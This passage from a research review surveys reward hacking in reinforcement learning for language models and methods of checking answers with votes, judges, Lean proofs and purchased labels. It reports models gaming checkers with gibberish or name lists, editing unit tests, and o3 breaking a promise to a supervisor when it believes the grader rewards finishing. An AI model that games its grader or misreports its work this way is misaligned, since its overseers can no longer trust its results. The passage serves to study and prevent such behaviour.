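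If Python didn't run the programs, the model would have to supply the outputs itself, as the models rewarded for writing "python" did in the arithmetic experiments.

### Confidence in place of tests

Rewarding a model's confidence in its program without running it is the training signal least connected to the task. Programs have no single final answer to vote on, so Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared four confidence rewards with ordinary test-based rewards in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems and measured its accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems.

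The four confidence rewards did well at first. One of them, which favours low uncertainty about each token, reached 16.6% after 30 steps, while the test-based reward reached 15.4% after 100. All four then levelled off or declined, and self-certainty fell to 9.3% by step 200. Solutions under the confidence rewards shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to roughly 1,000 or fewer at step 100, when those under test-based rewards were still about 5,300 tokens long.

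Some of the early gain may have come from shorter solutions rather than better programming. Early solutions averaged 7,300 tokens and the limit was 8,192, so many must have been cut off, and a reward that shortened them would have helped more of them finish. When Jin and colleagues doubled the limit in testing, the model trained on test results scored 17.9% at step 80, compared with 14.7% for the model trained with the best confidence reward.

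In the same study, training on confidence raised the model's confidence in both correct and wrong programs and narrowed the difference between them, so the signal became less informative the longer the model trained on it. A test suite with gaps still rejects many wrong programs after 400 steps, as it did in Zhang's experiment. A confidence reward has no such fixed standard because it doesn't check programs against anything outside the model.

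Switching from self-certainty to test-based rewards repaired the damage only when done early. A model that had trained on self-certainty for 50 steps reached 15.1% after 40 more steps with real tests, about the same as a model trained on tests from the start. A model that switched after 105 steps reached only 12.0%. The other confidence rewards did less lasting harm. With the token-uncertainty reward, the late switch still led to 14.8%.

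## What models learned from real checkers and judges

Researchers can't know in advance which mistakes a real checker will make, so they watch for signs of trouble during training. They grade the model's outputs twice, once with the checker that sets the reward and once with a stricter one. If the reward keeps rising while the stricter score stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting the checker. A judge with a fixed bias toward one feature, such as length, can widen the gap between the two scores because the model learns to produce more of that feature. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) says a fixed bias can't do this because it shifts a judge's scores by a constant, but that is true only if the judge overrates every answer equally.

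### A judge that tested well and trained badly

A model judge could accept some of the correct answers that rule-based matching rejects. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested this while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and in some runs a judge with 1.5 billion parameters then reviewed the answers that the program had not accepted. The second and third columns show how the judges performed on a fixed set of such answers. The last column shows the trained model's best average accuracy on six benchmarks. Before training, its average was 41.0%.

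| Checker | Correct answers rescued | Share of rescued answers that were correct | Best accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | None | Not applicable | 55.0% |
| Rules, then an off-the-shelf judge | 49% | 68% | 57.3% |
| Rules, then the same judge after training to verify answers | 62% | 73% | 55.6% |

The specially trained judge was better on both fixed measures but worse for training. After about 450 steps, the reward jumped, while GPT-4o graded fewer and fewer answers as correct on 1,000 sampled problems at each checkpoint. Benchmark accuracy then collapsed. The model had learned to submit a single meaningless symbol or a long string of gibberish.

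A fixed test can't reveal that a judge accepts junk answers if it contains none, but this weakness didn't always ruin a training run. In the earlier audit, the off-the-shelf judge accepted meaningless symbols 23.6% of the time, close to the trained judge's 29.5%, yet the model never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak to find the flaw. Chance may also explain this, since GRPO can't reinforce a junk answer until the model happens to write one. The judge that best resisted junk answers in the audit also held up in training, where its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

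Fuzzing tries to find such flaws before training by running a checker on many deliberately altered answers. Ray applied it to a faulty mathematics checker that accepted 83% of the wrong responses. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%, and stricter number matching cut it to zero. Ray built both the faulty checker and the strict one, so that result is unsurprising, and a test of existing software is more informative. In that test, one widely available checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which mentioned the right value without giving it as the final answer. A stricter program accepted none of them and still accepted all 40 correct responses, but it couldn't read 24% of the responses, compared with 10% for the other checker. The unreadable ones were all wrong here, but a model that wrote correct answers in those formats would lose its reward.

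Ray then had simple search programs pick whichever prepared answers earned the most reward. With the faulty mathematics checker, one program reached an average reward of 0.97, though only 15% of its answers were correct. The prepared answers already included the exploits, so the experiment shows how reward spreads an exploit but not whether a language model would discover it. Fuzzing would have flagged both of Huang and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter judges, though the model exploited only one. Fuzzing can therefore help a developer find faults to fix, but it can't reliably predict which ones a model will exploit.

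### Lists in place of rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles about trains. The model reads a description of each train's cars, is told which trains go east, and has to write a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The ordinary checker applies the model's answer to the same trains and compares the results with the correct directions. A list of the eastbound trains by name also passes, even though it isn't a general rule. To catch such lists, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars, keep colours and other properties the same, and check the same answer again. A list of the old names then fails, but a general rule still works.

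Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained for about 500 steps each, one rewarded by the ordinary checker and the other by the renaming check. With the ordinary checker, the reward and the stricter score rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward kept climbing while the stricter score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 on a 10-point scale. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. Only the checker differed between the two runs, so this is good evidence that the ordinary checker's blind spot caused the behaviour, although it comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle.

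The exploit probably spread because a list of names works on every train puzzle, whereas the gaps in Zhang's unit tests were specific to individual tasks.

Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to released models. On the hardest 250, GPT-5 nano found a valid general rule for only 3%, but another 184 of its answers (74%) passed the ordinary checker without one. The model's accuracy under that checker would therefore have been about 77%. For GPT-5 mini, the number of answers that passed without a valid rule rose from none at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

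The models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR produced none. This comparison is weaker than the training experiment, because the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and because two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR also produced none. The third, Olmo 3.1, which had trained for longer in the same way as one of those two, produced 13.

Renaming probably also misses some answers that don't generalize. A model could describe each eastbound train by its exact combination of cars instead of its name. That answer would still pass after the renaming, but it would be no more general than a list.

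### Rubrics

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so developers often write a rubric for each question, which is a list of weighted criteria. A judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. Credit is "wrong" when the judge gives it for a criterion that the response doesn't meet.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they measured the weighted share of the judge's newly credited criteria that three frontier models unanimously rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.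 Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern when trained on medical questions with the weak judge.

The share of wrong credits can rise even if exploitation isn't growing, because the model may be earning fewer correct ones. Suppose a judge grants 60 new credits correctly and 40 wrongly early in training. If the model later improves more slowly and earns only 20 new credits correctly, 40 wrong ones make up 67% of the total. But the medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model's reward kept rising.

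The model doesn't seem to have invented new tricks. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 cases of wrongly given credit into three main kinds: the response met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or discussed a related topic instead. The proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors. Training mostly produced more of the mistakes that the judge was already missing. However, these categories are broad and could hide new tricks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more controlled setup, planting known biases in a rubric judge to study how a model comes to exploit them.

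Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model answer with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. The weak judge's reward could not be used this way because it rose almost to the end.

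A better judge couldn't fix flaws in the rubric. After training on medical questions with the strong judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they followed the rubric. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. In this run, the source of errors did shift from the judge's misreadings to the rubric's omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting, so the exact figures could differ if the runs were repeated.

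### Rules and proofs in large training runs

Developers' reports on large models show that a training method can work at a scale few outside researchers can afford. The reports rarely include a second run with a different checker or a count of the errors the checker missed. Companies also have less reason to publish failed runs than successful ones.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explain that the Chinese company DeepSeek used rules and tests to reward reasoning because they had observed that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining those models would have been expensive. With rule-based rewards, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The best majority-vote runs described earlier collapsed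 after about 1,000 steps, although they used much smaller models and different settings.

The rules used to reward DeepSeek-R1-Zero checked its final answers and format but not whether its reasoning was readable. The reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the later DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. They also needed learned reward models for general requests, such as writing, where rules could not be used to assess the response. They used these models only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

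*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learns from proofs and disproofs verified by Lean. Each finished proof must also pass a separate check that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. This check guards against flaws in the software around Lean's kernel, but not against mistranslated problems. A language model translated about 1 million problems into 80 million formal statements, and in a test on 50 olympiad problems, it translated only 60% correctly.

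Hubert and colleagues argue that a mistranslated statement is still a useful exercise because AlphaProof has to prove or disprove it. This makes sense when the goal is to get better at proving things rather than to answer the original problem. The system also returns less often to statements it proves every time, which should keep trivial mistranslations from dominating. AlphaProof's results on hand-translated benchmarks improved throughout training, so the translation errors didn't prevent progress. Only a comparison with training on correct translations could show whether they slowed it.

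### A judge that trains alongside the prover

Lean can't check proofs in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek used a learned judge for these proofs, despite the work of retraining it. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs as sound, slightly flawed or wrong, and the judge learned to match their scores. But it could still invent faults in a bad proof and earn the full reward, because only the score counted. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real. This model's average quality score for the judge's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but it also supplied part of the judge's reward, so independent human ratings would be better evidence.

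As the prover improves, its mistakes become subtler, so Shao and colleagues retrain the judge on new proofs in each round. To label a proof, they run many reviews and check the reported faults. If enough reviews with confirmed faults agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If they confirm no faults, they label the proof correct. They discard unclear cases or send them to experts. In the last two rounds, they used only automatic labels. They say these labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure.

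Repeating the review helps catch faults that the judge detects only some of the time. If each review had a 10% chance of detecting a fault, 64 independent reviews would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the judge never detects a kind of fault, every review misses it, and the next judge trains on the flawed proof as a correct one. This would be confirmation bias in the judge. The prover may also miss these faults, because each round's prover starts from the judge's parameters.

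Humans graded the system's final proofs, which provides an outside test. With extensive searching and reviewing, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The judge was evidently good enough to train a very strong prover, but these scores don't measure how many flawed proofs the judge accepted during training.

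### Models that side with the grader

Fixing a checker removes one exploit, but a model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards may find another. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this tendency by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training.

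The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

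| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Averaged over 14 tests, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, the company's leadership and European law. The influence of those three relative to one another changed much less. The increase in the grader's influence was unclear on some individual tests.

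All of this comes from one training run, so it can't show how common the trend is. Højmark and colleagues also didn't vary the grader's accuracy during that run, so they can't say whether the grader's mistakes caused the trend or whether a perfect grader would have produced it too. Two models that Redwood Research had trained with unit-test rewards, and that had learned to edit the tests, provide some further evidence. On a choice of coding style, one shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. A comparison with models trained on tests that they couldn't edit would show how much of the increase came from the cheating itself.

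Højmark and colleagues also cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, as evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can make it behave badly in situations unlike those it trained on. They also summarize Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which the model's internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, the model's training reward fell. This suggests that the model earned part of its reward by attending to the grader, although suppressing internal activity can also impair a model in other ways.

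## Experiments that add a little outside checking

Checking every answer takes a lot of resources, and loops that rely on the model's own vote often collapse. Several groups have tried using a few reliable checks or many weak ones instead. In the arithmetic experiments with planted errors, using a perfect checker at every tenth step did not prevent collapse. Developers might need fewer checks if they could choose which answers to check. In these experiments, "wrong" refers to the final answer.

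### True answers for one problem in five

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained models on the DAPO problems for two passes, with eight samples per problem. Under majority-vote rewards, accuracy rose and then fell sharply, and the share of correct votes was declining before accuracy fell. When they skipped every problem with a wrong vote, training stayed stable. This is good evidence that the wrong votes caused the drop in accuracy, but skipping them requires a complete answer key.

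They then allowed themselves true answers for only 20% of the problems in each batch. To decide which answers would help most, they compared the GRPO advantages that the vote gives the samples, $\tilde A$, with those that the key would give, $A$:

$$\text{gap} = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert.$$

The gap is zero when the vote is right. With eight samples, it is 2.83 when every sample is wrong, because the answer key would then produce no update. It reaches its maximum of 5.66 when the samples split between a wrong winner and the correct answer, because the vote then pushes every sample in the wrong direction. Using the true answer for such a problem replaces a harmful update with a useful one.

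Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so their method, CARE, predicts the gap instead. A small classifier estimates how likely each vote is to be right, using the split among the answers, the lengths of the solutions and the model's internal activity. On mathematics, CARE keeps the votes rated most likely to be right as labels for 10% to 25% of the problems. A second classifier predicts the gap for the other problems, and the developer buys true answers for those with the largest predicted gaps. The model does not train on the remaining 55% to 70% of the batch. The developer also uses the bought answers to train the classifiers.

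The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. With random labelling, votes supplied the labels for the other 80% of problems.

| Model | Before training | Votes only | 20% true answers, random | 20% true answers, CARE | All true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
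| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 15.6% | 26.3% | 26.2% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

Labelling randomly chosen problems with true answers did not prevent collapse, probably because it left most of the wrong votes in place. If half the votes are wrong, using true answers for a random fifth of the problems still leaves 40% of the batch with wrong labels.

However, CARE also discards most of the votes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the problems. Random labelling worked better when Wang, Lu and colleagues dropped the vote labels and trained only on the true answers. CARE also beat a version that used the answer key to find the largest gaps but kept all the other votes. The choice still mattered, because accuracy fell when they replaced the second classifier with random selection. The figure of 20% also understates how much CARE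 relies on true answers, which make up 44% of its training labels for three of the models and 67% for the smallest.

The difference was much larger on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Qwen3-8B-Base solved 12.4% of these before training, 9.4% after training on votes and 10.5% with random labelling. It reached 91.0% with CARE and 92.7% with all the true answers.

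CARE adds little computing time. Training the 4-billion-parameter model took 22.2 hours with CARE and 20.5 hours on randomly chosen true answers alone. The main burden is obtaining about 3,500 answers per pass through the DAPO problems.

### A proof for the winning answer

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, replaced the human answers with formal proofs. Their method handles each problem as follows:

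1. The model in training writes eight solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate.
2. A separate model with 32 billion parameters translates the problem and the candidate answer into as many as eight formal statements in Lean. Another model checks whether they match the original and picks one.
3. A third model makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement, and Lean checks the proofs.
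4. If Lean accepts a proof, solutions with the candidate answer get a reward of 1 and all others get 0.
5. If Lean accepts none, a fallback reward called ResZero applies.

A missing proof doesn't show that the candidate is wrong, because the translation or the search for a proof may have failed. ResZero therefore gives the candidate a small penalty and ranks the other answers by their support. Let $\alpha$ be the candidate's share of the samples. For a solution $i$ with a different answer, let $z_i$ be the share of the other non-candidate solutions that agree with it, and $\bar z$ the average of these shares. The rewards are

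$$r_i = \alpha(z_i - \bar z) + c\alpha^2 \ \text{for other answers}, \qquad r_i = -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 \ \text{for the candidate},$$

with $c = 0.01$ in the experiments. Suppose four of the eight solutions give the candidate answer, three give another answer and one gives a third:

| Answer | Samples | Fallback reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproved candidate | 4 | −0.0025 | −0.02 |
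| Runner-up | 3 | 0.086 | 0.84 |
| Single vote | 1 | −0.248 | −2.42 |

The update barely changes the candidate's probability and mainly reinforces the runner-up, which nobody has checked. If the split were five to three, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would magnify the small penalty, making the update the exact reverse of the one from majority voting. Either update helps if the runner-up is correct, but does harm if the candidate was correct and the prover failed to prove it. If all eight samples agree on an unproved answer, every reward is zero, so the fallback can't correct a unanimous mistake.

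Chen, Fu and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks, five of them in mathematics.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Answers from a 72-billion-parameter model as labels | JURY-RL | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.95% | 32.64% | 35.13% | 35.40% | 35.56% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.01% | 30.92% | 32.00% | 31.85% | 31.53% |
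| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48% | 41.42% | 41.82% | 43.90% | 43.90% |

JURY-RL came within half a point of gold rewards on every model. But majority voting trailed gold rewards by only 0.6 to 2.9 points, so a better method had little room to improve on it. A harder training set such as DAPO, where the gap is usually larger, would be a more informative test.

Another result suggests that the scores are less precise than they look. In one variant, Chen, Fu and colleagues rewarded the candidate even when Lean accepted no proof. By their definition, this gives every solution the same reward as ordinary majority voting, yet the variant's averages on the two Qwen models were 4.4 and 7.3 points lower. They attribute the drop to rewarding unproved answers, but majority voting does that too, so chance or some other difference between the runs must explain it. ResZero's lead of 0.7 to 1.9 points over a fallback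 with no reward is therefore weak evidence that the fallback matters.

The method needs no human answers, but it draws on much more outside knowledge than Lean's kernel contains, because the models that translate and prove the statements are far larger than the ones being trained. Using a 72-billion-parameter model's answers as labels, without any proofs, worked nearly as well for two of the three trained models.

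Gupta and Joshi give JURY-RL's precision as 84.5%, with most of its errors coming from translation. Over 400 steps of training Qwen2.5-7B, the share of problems with a proved candidate rose from 53.0% to 70.7%, and the share with a correct candidate from 50.9% to 67.9%. If precision stayed at 84.5%, the system approved a wrong candidate on about 8% of all problems at the start and 11% at the end. Because fewer candidates were wrong by the end, the share of wrong candidates it approved would have doubled, from about 17% to 34%. This estimate is rough, but it is consistent with a blind spot.

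A training step took about 100 seconds with an answer key, and the proofs initially added about 200 seconds. The extra time shrank later because the system stored its results and the same answers recurred. Also checking the second and third most common answers did not improve accuracy.

### Running code to adjust the vote

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adjusts the vote with a check that needs fewer resources. A language model turns the reasoning in each sample into a short Python program and runs it. If the output matches the sample's answer, that sample counts as several votes. The answer with the most votes then sets the rewards as usual.

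This raised average accuracy on three sets of competition problems by 1.5 to 2.9 points over ordinary majority voting for five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. Some of the majority-vote scores came from the original experiments, so differences in implementation may explain part of these gains.

When the check is unreliable, giving confirmed samples extra votes is safer than discarding all the others. Suppose 40 of 64 samples are correct, eight share a wrong answer, and the rest are scattered. The programs confirm one correct sample and two of the eight wrong ones. If only confirmed samples could vote, the wrong answer would win by two votes to one. If each confirmed sample counts as five votes and every other sample as one, the correct answer wins by 44 to 16.

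The same weights can correct a mistake when the vote is closer. Suppose 20 samples share a wrong answer and 15 are correct, and the programs confirm two of the wrong samples and five of the correct ones. The correct answer wins 35 to 28. But if 60 of the 64 samples shared a mistake, confirming the other four would give them only 20 votes against 60.

The check can also miss mistakes in a sample's reasoning, because the program follows that reasoning. In the restaurant example, a sample that left out the appetizer got 96 dollars. A program that repeated its calculation would also get 96 and confirm the wrong answer. Running code is good at catching arithmetic slips, but the language model that writes the program would have to notice that the appetizer was missing.

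### Self-judging when checks are easy

A model might manage without outside help if checking is easy enough. When He and colleagues had models judge their own answers to Countdown puzzles, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from above 60% to over 80%. The method worked on this version with both of the prompts they tried, but on the base version with only one.

A short program can check Countdown expressions perfectly with almost no computation, so self-judging has no practical advantage there. On harder tasks, a model may improve more at solving problems than at judging solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and tested them as judges of another model's solutions. Judging accuracy rose by 4.4 points for the largest model, barely changed for the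 smallest and fell by 4.6 points for the other. Training the models to judge their own solutions made all three better judges, but that training used an answer key.

### Stabilisers that use no outside information

Other methods try to make the model's own signal more reliable. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) describes SCRL, which rewards the majority answer only when the samples agree strongly. When they don't, it uses the model's uncertainty to decide which answers to discourage. This should reduce training on weakly supported mistakes, but SCRL still rewards a wrong answer if the samples strongly agree on it. It has no outside information to correct such a mistake, while CARE can learn from the answers it gets from an outside source.

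Voting across paraphrases has a similar limit. Chen, Fu and colleagues argue that it usually only delays reward hacking, because a shortcut can eventually spread to every wording. In their runs, it scored 2.1 points above ordinary voting on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and slightly below it on the other two models. Taking labels from a slowly updated copy of the model has a better record. Training remained stable throughout Zhang and colleagues' runs, and nobody has shown that this method must eventually fail. Developers can use a small labelled set to decide when to stop any of these runs, but it doesn't correct the labels used for training.

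### Other tasks, other models and longer runs

Running code works well for checking calculations, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* extends this approach to knights-and-knaves puzzles with a logic solver. Lean requires a precise mathematical statement, which is harder to write for harder problems. JURY-RL's translator wrote valid Lean for 97.1% of the problems in one standard benchmark but only 66.7% of those in AIME 2025, and valid Lean can still misstate the problem. Buying answers could work in any field where experts can give definite ones, but not for essays or open-ended advice.

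None of these checks would reliably catch a right answer that rests on bad reasoning, and neither would an answer key. Even in JURY-RL, a separate model produces the proof, which shows only that the answer is correct.

The gains extend beyond Qwen. CARE matched the full answer key on Phi-4-mini, and code checks improved two Llama models by 2.0 and 2.8 points on average. JURY-RL beat majority voting on Llama by only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

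How long the protection lasts is less certain. The main CARE runs lasted about 540 steps, long enough for voting alone to collapse, and the JURY-RL runs lasted about 400. The best majority-vote runs by He and colleagues lasted longer than that before collapsing, so surviving a run of this length doesn't show that a method prevents collapse permanently. CARE may have the best chance of lasting, because it keeps getting true answers as the model's mistakes change.
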